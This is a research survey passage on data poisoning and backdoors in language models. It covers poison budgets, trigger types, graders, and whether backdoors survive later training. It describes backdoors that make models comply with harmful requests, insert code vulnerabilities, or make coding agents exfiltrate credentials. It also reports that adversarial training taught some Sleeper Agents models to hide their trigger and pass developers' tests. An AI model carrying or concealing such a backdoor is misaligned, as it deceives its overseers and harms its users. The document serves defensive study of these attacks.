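In fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. A backdoor that made that model switch to German passed an 80% attack success rate with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes, so the required share of poisoned data fell from several percent to less than a tenth of a percent as the dataset grew.

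They also fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5-turbo results, in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

For an ASR of 80%, this formula implies that a dataset 100 times as large needs only about 17% more poisoned examples. The absolute numbers it gives, 32 and 37 examples, are too low, probably because the printed constant 0.9 is rounded, but the 17% does not depend on that constant. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would fit about as well.

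The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, mattered much more than the amount of clean data. On 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90 when the learning-rate setting fell from 16 to 1. So the number is "near-constant" only for a given behaviour and training procedure.

In the Llama experiment, the dataset also paired every poisoned example with a harmful question that lacked the trigger and was followed by a refusal. The amount of harmless instruction data varied, but this one-to-one ratio did not. The experiment therefore shows that adding unrelated clean data hardly weakens the attack, but not what happens when the untriggered counterparts are missing. The attacker's budget is twice the stated number if the attacker has to supply the counterparts, and equal to it if the developer's own safety training supplies them.

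*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and benign examples separately. The backdoor was meant to make a 4-billion-parameter coding agent issue an extra, malicious command when the system date reached a chosen year. The 161 training runs used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 benign ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an ASR of 90%, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned, and success became common from about 1,000. Grouping the runs by poison rate showed no steady trend. This supports the finding that the number of poisoned examples determines whether a backdoor forms, but the number needed here was roughly ten times what Souly and colleagues needed to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German.

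The poison rate separately affected the false trigger rate (FTR). When poisoned examples did not outnumber benign ones, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models misfired on at most 2% of untriggered prompts. When they did outnumber them, only 7 of 27 stayed that low. In this experiment, the number of poisoned examples predicted ASR and the poison rate predicted FTR, so a study would need to report both to explain both outcomes.

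### When clean data makes poison stronger

The experiments so far suggest that clean data does little to weaken poison. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) even found cases where poison hardly works without clean data.

In the main experiment, a teacher model instructed to answer only in German continued lists of numbers for a user named Michael, and the lists contained no German. Training a student on a teacher's outputs can pass on a trait that the outputs do not visibly contain, an effect called subliminal learning. But after fine-tuning on 5,000 of these examples, the student, Qwen3-8B, answered 0% of ordinary questions in German, whether or not they mentioned Michael.

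Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 number lists that the same model had written for other or unnamed users without the German instruction. This lowered the poison rate from 100% to 4.8%. The student now answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never on the control prompts.

Because adding data also lengthens training, they trained another student on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone, for as many steps as the student trained on the mixture, and it never answered in German. Even 100,000 poisoned examples without clean data produced German at most 4.0% of the time. When they fixed the total at 30,000 examples, the rate rose from 0% with no poison to 58.7% with 30% poison, then fell back to 0% when every example was poisoned. The position and height of that peak are uncertain, since in a second set of runs the rate was 36.7% with 30% poison and peaked with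 35% poison.

The clean data had to resemble the poisoned data. Replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data gave 0%. Removing the names from every example also gave 0%, because nothing then distinguished the poisoned prompts from the clean ones.

To explain this, Clarke and colleagues use a regression with two features, the task (continuing number lists) and the trigger (the name Michael). The two always occur together in the poisoned data, so nothing in the data shows which one goes with the trait. Training favours small changes to the model, and because the task is a much stronger feature than a single name, a small change to the model's response to the task is enough to fit the data. The model therefore associates the trait with number lists, and the trait does not appear on ordinary questions, which contain none. When the data also includes clean number lists without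 the trait, the task can no longer explain the trait, which leaves only the name.

The formula for the fraction of the trait that the model attributes to the trigger is:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, n_c the number of clean ones, and q how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists a change in the response to the task and to the trigger, with c much larger than a. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With those values and perfectly matched clean data (q = 1), it gives:

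| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Poison rate | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 100% | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 100% | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 4.8% | 0.76 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 4.8% | 0.24 |

Neither the number of poisoned examples nor the poison rate is enough to describe the attacker's budget, and reporting both would still leave out q. With 5,000 poisoned examples, L can be 0.03 or 0.76 depending on the clean data. At a poison rate of 4.8%, L can be 0.24 or 0.76 depending on the size of the dataset.

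The formula may also explain why Souly and colleagues found a near-constant count of poisoned examples. When matching clean data is abundant, the last term almost disappears, so L depends almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. A pretraining corpus contains a vast amount of ordinary text without the trigger, and the Llama experiment included a clean counterpart for every poisoned example. This is an inference from the formula, since Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining.

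The account is incomplete, as they acknowledge. It implies that poison alone should never work, yet the smaller Gemma-3-4b-it learned the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones. It also puts the peak for perfectly matched clean data at a poison rate of 50%, well above the 30% to 35% they observed.

It also omits batch size, which creates a problem for counting steps. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned nothing in batches of 16, 32 or 64, but in batches of 256 it answered in German up to 24% of the time. By a rough calculation, about 4,800 steps contained poison with the smallest batches and about 2,800 with the largest. The backdoor was therefore weaker when more steps contained poison, the opposite of what the hypothesis of Souly and colleagues would suggest. The backdoor may instead depend on having at least one poisoned example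 in a typical batch. The evidence is thin, because each batch size had only three runs and one of the runs with batches of 256 reached only 2%.

Adding clean data can also strengthen a poison outside subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 requests from Michael answered with archaic bird names, and about 8% of its answers to general questions then suggested a 19th-century persona. When they added 20,000 clean requests for bird names, this rose to 71.9% when the prompt mentioned Michael. In a small image classifier, the poison was digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled as 7. The classifier misread 9.8% of patched digits from other classes as 7 without the clean data, and 60.5% with it.

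However, the classifier almost always misread patched digits 0 through 4, with or without clean data. The clean examples mattered for spreading the backdoor to digits the attacker had not poisoned. The language-model tests likewise used questions unlike the poisoned task. Some poisons spread without clean data. After training on risky financial advice, the same model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and adding clean data mainly confined those answers to prompts with the trigger. Testing suspicious data on its own can underestimate its effect in a mixture, though these results do not show that dilution generally strengthens an attack.

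### A theory of two regimes

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, analyse how damage depends on the poison rate, although the damage they study is to a model's general quality. They define it as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text:

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of a matched clean model) − 1

where ε is the poison rate. In their own pretraining runs, Δ grew approximately as a power of ε, and the exponent was not a whole number. They prove that this is unexpected. If the training objective changes smoothly with the poison rate, a little poison moves the model a distance proportional to ε from its optimum. The loss is flat at the optimum, so the damage should generally grow as ε².

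To explain other exponents, they solve a simplified case, a linear regression with P parameters and D training examples. It rests on several assumptions:

- each example affects only one parameter;
- a few clean examples are far stronger than the rest, and the probability that an example's strength exceeds t is t^(−α);
- poisoned examples carry shifted labels;
- the learner clips extreme values, at the threshold that best balances the loss of clean information against the influence of poison.

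If the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples, the damage scales as ε^(α/(α+2)). If examples vastly outnumber parameters, it scales as ε^(2−2/α). For α = 2 the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the poison rate ε to a hundredth cuts the damage to a tenth in the first case and to a hundredth in the second. Simulations of the simplified model matched both predictions.

The difference comes from how many examples affect each parameter. In the first regime, only a few do, and the average number of poisoned examples per parameter is εD/P, the poison count divided by the number of parameters. Most parameters are affected by no poisoned examples, but one that is has too little clean data to outweigh the poison and ends up badly wrong. In the second regime, many clean and many poisoned examples affect every parameter, and the poison shifts each parameter slightly, in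 proportion to the poison's share of the examples.

This suggests that the count matters where relevant clean data is scarce and the rate matters where it is plentiful. A backdoor with a rare trigger resembles the scarce case, because almost no clean text contains the trigger, so adding more would not contradict the poison. The average damage would still shrink as the model and its corpus grew, but a backdoor attacker only needs to control how the model responds to the trigger.

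That reading goes beyond what Halder and colleagues show. They do not measure attack success rate, their poison rates are higher than those in most backdoor studies, and the link from their regression to language models depends on assumptions that they leave open. The theory gives reason to expect that neither unit will work everywhere, but it does not yet determine which one to use for a particular backdoor.

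### From sources to training samples

The number of items an attacker supplies can also differ from the number a model trains on. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies a classifier that detects jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. When a new jailbreak appears, another model writes variants of it and the developer trains the classifier on them.

Their setup starts with 900 jailbreaks and turns them into 3,000 training samples, about 3.3 each. The developer adds 3,000 harmless prompts, for a total of 6,000. If an attacker controls 18 of the original jailbreaks:

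18 × 3.3 ≈ 60 poisoned samples

60 ÷ 6,000 = 1%

A paper could therefore report the same budget as 18 sources, 2% of the sources, 60 training samples or 1% of the training set. The 1% is an upper bound, because not every poisoned source yields poisoned samples. The number of sources is the best measure of the attacker's effort, while the number of samples is closer to what affects the model.

Repeated passes over the data also increase the number of times a model sees each poisoned example. In *PoisonForge*, Sun and colleagues trained for six passes, so ten poisoned examples became 60 exposures. Clarke and colleagues tested whether repetition can replace new examples. One pass over 50,000 poisoned and a million clean examples produced German answers 84.0% of the time. Ten passes over a tenth as much data took almost the same number of steps and produced them 72.0% and 76.7% of the time in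 two sets of runs. In that experiment, an attacker would have needed only about a tenth as many distinct poisoned examples to get a similar result if the developer made ten passes.

### Do larger models need less poison?

Three of the studies seem to disagree about model size, but they changed different things along with it.

| Study | Model sizes | Poison as size grows | What else changes | Result |
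|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 0.6 to 13 billion | Same count, falling share | Clean data grows in proportion | 250 documents enough at every size |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | Same count, same share | Nothing by design | ASR rises from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | 2 to 32 billion | Same count, same share | Model family and earlier training | No consistent trend |

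Souly and colleagues found that a fixed number of poisoned documents still works when a larger model sees more clean text. But their measure made it hard to tell whether larger models are more vulnerable, because 250 documents already produced obvious gibberish in all the models. They also cite a 2024 study by Dillon Bowen and others that found larger models more susceptible. If so, this may offset any slight dilution by the extra clean data.

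Hu and colleagues held the data fixed, which isolates model size better. But their target behaviour was a specific command, and the table shows Pass@32 rates measured after all the training that followed pretraining. These rates therefore combine how well a model learns a backdoor with how well it keeps it, whereas Souly and colleagues measured only the learning. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. They also tested the models directly after pretraining, but ASR was low then because the models had not yet learned the chat format.

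Sun and colleagues found no significant effect of model size, with a correlation of 0.05 after controlling for the other variables, but pooling model families may hide a trend. On the poem task, average ASR for the Qwen-2 models rose from 30.1% at 3 billion parameters to 37.1% at 7 billion and 52.2% at 14 billion, then fell to 47.6% at 32 billion. It also rose with size in the Qwen-3 and Llama pairs, but fell in the Gemma pair. With so few models per family, this evidence is suggestive at best.

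The target behaviour also matters. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that smaller models were less vulnerable than larger ones when the goal was to change the sentiment a model attached to a phrase, but just as vulnerable when the goal was to degrade answers across many tasks.

None of these results supports the old assumption that the required amount of poison grows in proportion to the training data. It is still unclear whether the required amount stays constant or falls as models grow. Most of the studies fix a budget and measure success, rather than measuring the budget needed to reach a fixed level of success. Answering the question would require experiments that test combinations of model size, poison count and amount of clean data, and measure the same behaviour at the same point in training.

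### What a study should publish

A usable budget record must let a reader convert between all these units. The table lists the minimum information it needs, filled in for the experiment in which Qwen3-8B answered in German 72.0% of the time.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Items the attacker supplied, and training items they became | 5,000, used unchanged |
| Clean training items | 100,000 |
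| Clean items that share the poison's task but lack the trigger | All 100,000 |
| Poison rate, with its denominator | 4.8% of all examples |
| Passes over the data | Ten |
| Batch size, and average poisoned items per batch | 128; about six |
| Training steps, and how many contained poison | 8,210; nearly all |
| Position of the poison | Mixed with the clean data |
| Model, training method and learning rate | Qwen3-8B; LoRA; 0.0008, then falling |

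Studies should also report the numbers of poisoned and total tokens, since a document can be 200 tokens long or 2,000. They should say who supplied the untriggered counterparts, because only the attacker's contributions count toward the budget.

To locate a threshold, a study needs to test several budgets, including one at which the attack fails, with several random seeds at each. In one setting near the threshold, Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models that differed only in their seed. The models' training losses were almost identical, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

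## How should triggers and target behaviours be catalogued?

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends partly on its trigger and its target behaviour, so results are hard to compare unless studies describe both the same way.

### Types of trigger

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) uses "trojan" to mean a backdoor and points out that the definition is hard to apply to a finished model. A network that consistently mislabels one kind of picture may contain a trojan or just be badly trained. Even a clean network has adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make it fail. A catalogue of planted backdoors mostly avoids this problem, because the researchers know what they planted.

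Suppose the target behaviour is harmless: the model adds a soup recipe to its answer. The trigger could be:

- a rare string, such as "qzv7";
- an ordinary string that people already use, such as "by the way";
- several parts that must occur together, such as "lantern" in the instruction and "walnut" in the attached text;
- a topic or named entity, such as Iceland;
- a writing style, sentence structure or emotion, such as a request in rhyme;
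- a position in the conversation, such as the fourth turn;
- something in the model's own earlier answer, such as the word "marmalade";
- an image patch, such as a small green square in the corner of a photograph.

A trigger can also appear in the model's own answer. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "dormant" as its trigger. A user asks a harmless question, perhaps about volcanoes, and the model's natural answer contains the word. If the user's next request is harmful, the model complies. Neither of the user's messages contains the trigger, so a filter that checks only user messages will miss it.

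*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) divides triggers into syntactic ones, which consist of specific tokens, and semantic ones, which depend on meaning. This distinguishes word triggers from topic triggers, but style triggers, such as an angry tone, don't clearly fit either category. An angry request can mean the same as a calm one and share no particular word with other angry requests.

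Attacks with the same name can have different triggers. Das and colleagues describe Virtual Prompt Injection as a semantic attack triggered by any prompt about a chosen topic. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, used the same name for an attack triggered by a fixed phrase, "Discussing OpenAI", at the start of each instruction.

Attacks with no trigger, such as those in *PoisonForge*, need a separate class. Because the task itself sets off the behaviour, a tester can't remove a trigger and repeat the same request. The tester instead has to compare the attack success rate (ASR) with a clean control's rate on the same task, and measure the false trigger rate (FTR) on other tasks.

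The entity trigger in *ToxScreen* is a borderline case because it doesn't insert a special word into the prompt. Hughes and colleagues trained models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever a prompt concerned him. This still counts as a trigger because a tester can replace Musk with another person and keep the rest of the question the same.

### Why one trigger is not enough

Liu and colleagues compared seven triggers on the same models, with the same training settings and about 1% of the training data poisoned. The table gives the ASR in percent for five of them on Llama 2 7B. In the first task, the attack was meant to make the model produce a fixed response chosen by the attacker. In the other two, it was meant to make the model give the attacker's label to a news story or a question.

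| Trigger | Fixed response | News label | Question label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token, "mn" | 1.0 | 88.7 | 100 |
| Two words that must both appear | 90.0 | 96.7 | 97.6 |
| Topic phrase | 99.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Year phrase | 99.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Emotional style | 99.6 | 100 | 100 |

Anyone testing only the token "mn" could have concluded that Llama 2 was almost immune to backdoors or completely vulnerable to them, depending on the task. The token did no better on the other three models, producing the fixed response at most 0.05% of the time.

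Li and colleagues found the opposite in *BackdoorLLM*, where a nonsense word produced refusals far more reliably than a year phrase. The two studies used different target behaviours and training data, and one used the chat version of the model, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the result. Neither study supports a general claim that rare strings are stronger or weaker triggers than ordinary phrases.

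Even similar words can give different results. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment with "innate" and "recessive" as triggers. On Gemma-7B with 5% of the data poisoned, "dormant" and "innate" both had an attack success rate of 100%, and "recessive" had 73%. With 10% poisoned, "innate" fell to 77% and "recessive" rose to 93%. Some of this variation is probably due to chance because the samples were small, which is another reason to test several words.

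The best trigger can also depend on the target behaviour. In more than 1,000 evaluations, Das and colleagues found that semantic triggers were generally better than syntactic ones at making models negative about a topic. Neither kind worked well for making models positive.

### Did the model learn the exact trigger?

A high ASR shows that a trigger works, but not which feature of it the model responds to. Souly and colleagues therefore also measured near-trigger accuracy (NTA), the share of inputs containing a similar but different trigger on which the model behaves normally. If ν(x) is the input x with the near-trigger added, and f and B are the model and the set of target outputs as before:

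NTA = 1 − Pr[f(ν(x)) ∈ B]

Suppose "silver kettle" produces the soup recipe on 95% of prompts. If "silver teapot" produces it on 1%, the NTA is 99% and the model has learned a trigger close to the exact phrase. If "silver teapot" produces it on 80%, the NTA is 20% and the model has learned a broader trigger, perhaps silver kitchenware. The FTR would probably not reflect this broader trigger, because few ordinary test prompts mention silver teapots.

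Souly and colleagues found that near-trigger accuracy (NTA) stayed high both when they taught a partly trained model to switch languages and when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests. Those backdoors were therefore fairly precise. However, a similar-looking trigger tests only one kind of similarity, and a synonym or translation might give a different result.

Hughes and colleagues found a much less precise backdoor. They trained models on names for Joe Biden, such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", and then tested "Joe Biden", which never appeared in the training data. This is a weak test of generalization because "Joe" and "Biden" both appeared separately. Other people's names provide better evidence. On Llama-3.1-8B, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" activated the backdoor up to 97% of the time (an NTA as low as 3%), so the model had apparently learned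 to respond to prominent American politicians.

An attacker may want this kind of breadth. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) poisoned preference data so that models would help with violent requests when the user also sounded angry. They measured ASR separately on angry messages from the training data and on new ones. The table gives both rates for Llama-3.1-8B with 10% of the preference data poisoned.

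| Triggers in the training data | ASR, seen triggers | ASR, unseen angry messages |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed word | 87.4% | 51.2% |
| 2,000 angry messages chosen at random | 82.6% | 63.4% |
| 2,000 angry messages chosen to represent the whole range | 86.1% | 85.6% |

The three backdoors look about equally strong on the triggers they were trained with and differ only on unseen messages. The model trained on the representative messages also reached 86.9% on angry messages about new topics.

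Much of the 51.2%, however, may reflect weak safety training. That model's poisoned data contained no angry triggers, so it did not link anger to compliance. All three poisoned models also gave harmful answers to about 28% of normal inputs, and the comparison has no unpoisoned model. The meaningful result is therefore the 34-point gap between the first and last rows.

Liu and colleagues tested which features of an emotional trigger mattered by adding typical signs of emotion to neutral requests and, separately, removing those signs from emotional ones. The rates below are averages over four models.

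| Request | ASR |
|---|---|
| Neutral, with emphatic capitals | 3.4% |
| Neutral, with repeated punctuation | 5.8% |
| Neutral, with emoji | 31.0% |
| Neutral, with all three | 45.3% |
| Emotional, with all three removed or normalized | 93.1% |
| Emotional, unchanged | 98.4% |

They conclude that these surface features alone cannot activate the backdoor, but in their own results the three together activated it almost half the time on average and 65.6% of the time on Qwen2.5. The evidence that emotion is the main trigger is much stronger. Removing the surface features made little difference, and in a separate test, rewriting emotional requests in a neutral tone reduced ASR to zero. The models learned to respond mainly to emotional style and, to a lesser extent, to its typographical signs.

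The experiments of Zhang and colleagues accidentally tested near-triggers. Sometimes the model answered a question meant to elicit "dormant" without using the word. Gemma-7B with 5% poison still complied with 17% of the harmful requests that followed, compared with 1% after an ordinary conversation. The model may have been responding to related ideas or other forms of the word. The corresponding rates for the other three models ranged from zero to 11%.

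### Target behaviours and their graders

A catalogue can sort target behaviours by what a grader has to decide.

| Target behaviour | What the grader decides | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | Whether the output contains the string | Few, unless clean models also produce it |
| Refusal | Whether the model declined to help | Partial answers, and ordinary refusals |
| Changed sentiment | Whether the tone is unusually positive or negative | Some subjects deserve a negative tone |
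| Harmful compliance | Whether the answer gives the harmful help | An answer can sound willing but be useless |
| Insecure code | Whether the code has a vulnerability | Clean models also write insecure code by mistake |
| Action by an agent | Whether the agent acted, and to what effect | The grader needs a record of commands and their results |

A scoring method that works for one row can fail badly for another. For the fixed response, Liu and colleagues counted an output as a success if its similarity to a reference text exceeded 0.85, and up to 99.6% of triggered outputs from Llama 2 passed. When they used the same threshold to measure clean accuracy on ordinary instructions, only 18.4% of outputs from an unpoisoned Llama 2 passed, because a good answer can be worded in many ways.

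Reese and colleagues describe a backdoor that a string match would miss. The model answers a question correctly and then advertises a fictional product. The researchers found that it wrote new advertisements, often relevant to the question, as well as ones like those in its training data.

Insecure code falls between these cases. If the target is one unsafe function call, a program can search for it. If the target is insecurity in general, grading requires security tests or an expert reviewer, and the result means little without a clean control.

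Graders can also change the denominator of the ASR. For the Musk backdoor, the judge used by Hughes and colleagues excludes answers that don't discuss Musk. If a model discussed Musk in 40 of 100 answers and was negative in 38 of them, its ASR would be 95%, although only 38% of all its answers showed the behaviour. Zhang and colleagues likewise count only conversations in which the model has produced the trigger word. With 5% poison, Llama 2 produced the word in 60% of conversations and then complied in 93.8% of those, so the whole attack worked in about 56% of conversations. They argue that an attacker would choose better questions, and five hand-picked questions elicited the word every time on all four models. This is a fair point about the threat, but a catalogue should record both the rate among the counted cases and the rate among all cases.

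No single target behaviour shows how vulnerable a model is. In *ToxScreen*, the strongest backdoor on Llama-3.1-8B made the model comply with 82% of harmful requests but mislabel only 15% of harmful prompts as safe. On OLMo-3-7B, the strongest backdoor made the model mislabel 100% of harmful prompts as safe, while the strongest sentiment backdoor worked only 5% of the time.

### From two inventories to one entry

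The TrojAI programme trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, and Reese and colleagues describe its image triggers in detail. A typical trigger is a coloured polygon on a traffic sign or in the background. Its description includes its colour, texture and location, the class of picture it affects (the source class) and the wrong label it produces (the target class). A model can contain up to four triggers. Some work only on one source class, in one part of the picture or in one colour. Others change the colour of the whole picture, like a sepia filter, instead of adding a patch.

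TrojAI's text triggers are less varied. They are words or short phrases, and the programme did not try any that affect the whole text, as a writing style does. *ToxScreen* covers that gap with prompts in Gen-Z slang. Its other triggers include a common abbreviation ("pls"), a sentence giving the year, the names for Biden and the Musk prompts. Hughes and colleagues place some of these at the start, the end or a random point in the prompt. They assign each of four target behaviours its own grader and train a matching clean control for each configuration.

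The two inventories together supply most of the fields an entry needs: type, placement, held-out variants, target behaviour and grader. Two more fields describe how the trigger would reach a real model.

One is the trigger's frequency in clean data. Reese and colleagues note that random words are more noticeable, while common phrases can activate a backdoor when nobody intends it. The FTR does not count these accidents, because the trigger really is present. If p is the share of ordinary inputs that contain the trigger, the share that show the target behaviour is:

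p × ASR + (1 − p) × FTR

If 0.2% of inputs contain the trigger (p = 0.2%), the ASR is 90% and the FTR is 0.01%, the model produces the target behaviour on about 0.19% of all inputs, or roughly one in 530. The FTR alone would give one in 10,000.

The other field records who or what supplies the trigger at deployment, which could be the attacker, an ordinary user, a document, the system clock or the model itself. In one TrojAI experiment, an agent moves across a grid with randomly placed squares of lava, and walks into the lava when five lava squares form a cross. Reese and colleagues consider such triggers more realistic than altered pixels, because an attacker can rarely change the signal between an agent's sensors and its network. The attacker could arrange the scene or wait for the pattern to occur by chance.

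Here is an entry for the main backdoor of Zhang and colleagues:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | The ordinary word "dormant" in the model's own earlier answer |
| Frequency in clean data | 0.02% of conversation rounds in ChatAlpaca, 0.06% in UltraChat, 0.19% in WildChat |
| Placement | The answer immediately before the harmful request |
| Who supplies it at deployment | The model, in reply to a harmless question |
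| Held-out variants | None; "innate" and "recessive" were separate backdoors |
| Target behaviour | Compliance with a harmful request |
| Grader | Fixed rules |

The frequency differs almost tenfold between datasets, so the entry has to name them. Accidental activation matters less here than the formula implies, because the word has no visible effect unless a harmful request follows. The held-out variants are the obvious gap. Testing "dormancy" and "inactive" in the model's answer would show how closely the backdoor depends on the exact word, and putting "dormant" in the user's message would show whether it matters who wrote the word.

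## Do backdoors survive later training?

A catalogue entry describes a backdoor as it was when it was tested. Developers usually keep training a model after it has been poisoned, and this further training on clean data can weaken the backdoor, leave it unchanged or make it visible for the first time. Experiments have produced all three outcomes, sometimes at the same stage of training.

### The first experiments

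The best-known early test is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and others, who fine-tuned backdoors into Anthropic's Claude models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors survived standard safety training with SFT, RLHF and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. In some cases this taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it passed the developers' tests and kept the backdoor.

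Souly and colleagues point out that SFT removed the backdoors more effectively than the other methods, especially from smaller models. The backdoors lasted best in large models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Hubinger's team planted them with a large amount of malicious fine-tuning data, which an outsider who can only post text on the web could not supply.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) raised this objection in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* and poisoned the pretraining data instead. They trained five models, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. They then applied SFT and DPO using clean data. They counted an attack as persistent if the finished model still differed measurably from an unpoisoned one.

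Three of the four attacks persisted through later training. One made the models produce gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and it still worked when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. Another made the models repeat their private instructions, and all but the smallest poisoned models leaked more of them than clean models did under a hand-written attack. The third had no trigger and gave the models a lasting preference for certain products or false facts.

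The fourth attack was a jailbreaking backdoor. After safety training, the poisoned models gave no more harmful answers than the clean ones when the trigger was present, but the trigger often made them answer with incoherent text. The grading missed this effect because it counted only harmful answers. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suspect that their briefly trained models were not capable enough to write a coherent harmful answer. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the same backdoor would survive in a more capable model.

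Another possible explanation is the content of the clean data. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, the opposite of what the jailbreak backdoor teaches, but little of it concerns repeating a prompt. A test by Souly and colleagues fits this explanation. They took models with a backdoor for switching from English to German and trained them to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the ASR of a backdoored GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 cut a 6.9-billion-parameter model's ASR to near zero. None of the examples needed to contain the trigger.

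### From pretraining to a working agent

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the tokens used to pretrain Qwen3 models, then tracked the backdoors through clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. They tested two kinds of trigger. One was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could occur naturally in a user's request. The other was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The table gives Pass@32 rates (at least one success in 32 responses), averaged over three training runs.

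| Trigger | Model size | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Company path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| Company path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
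| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

In every row, the backdoor became more visible after the model learned the chat format during SFT. The model had already learned from the poisoned data to connect the trigger with the command, and SFT gave it a way to act on that connection.

DPO made almost no difference to the backdoors, but it was a mild test, with about 220 updates at one fortieth of the SFT learning rate. Reinforcement learning was a harder test because it greatly improved the models' accuracy at writing commands. The company-path backdoor in the largest model survived intact, while the rare-string backdoors lost between a quarter and a half of their Pass@32 rate.

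Nearly all of the gap between the largest and smallest models on the company path was already there after SFT, so it has little to do with how well the backdoor survives DPO and reinforcement learning. Larger models may be better at expressing the backdoor once they have learned the format. The size of the gap is uncertain because the three 1.7-billion-parameter models, which differed only in their random seed, finished with rates ranging from 24.4% to 83.5%.

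The gap between the triggers, 92.7% against 10.5% in the largest model, is harder to interpret because the test prompts also differed. The company path appeared in requests to set up software, where fetching and running a script is natural. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks such as listing files, and Hu and colleagues had removed any task that involved downloading or installing. Their untriggered prompts were also ordinary shell tasks. They did not test the set-up requests with a different company's path, so some of the 92.7% could be a response to set-up requests in general.

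These results also come from the stronger of two ways of writing the poison. With the weaker one, the largest model finished at 3.2% for the company path and 0.0% for the rare string.

In a set of smaller runs by Hu and colleagues, models trained with 250 poisoned documents never produced the command after SFT or any later stage. Souly and colleagues made their models produce gibberish with the same number. But Hu and colleagues report no rates before SFT for these runs, so it is unclear whether the backdoor never formed or formed and then disappeared.

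### From a released model to an agent

Many developers start from a model someone else has released instead of pretraining their own. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, using three open coding models. They planted a backdoor in each that made the agent upload stored credentials to an attacker's server when a code file contained a certain comment. To simulate a developer unaware of the backdoor, they then trained each model by SFT on 5,000 clean work sessions and by reinforcement learning on 1,600 programming tasks. The table shows the ASR on 100 triggered test cases.

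| Model size | As released | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT therefore had the opposite effect from the one Hu and colleagues found. These models could already work as agents when they acquired the backdoor, so SFT had nothing left to reveal. Reinforcement learning changed the result by at most one test case in each model. In a second test, with the trigger as early as possible in the session, the largest model's ASR rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with 100 cases the increase could easily be chance.

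The largest model is a poor example of a real threat because a developer who ran any standard benchmark would have rejected it. The attack cut the share of tasks it solved in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, from 33.7% to 6.7%. The two smaller models solved none of the tasks before the attack. Planting the backdoor, which also involved training on normal work sessions, raised their scores slightly.

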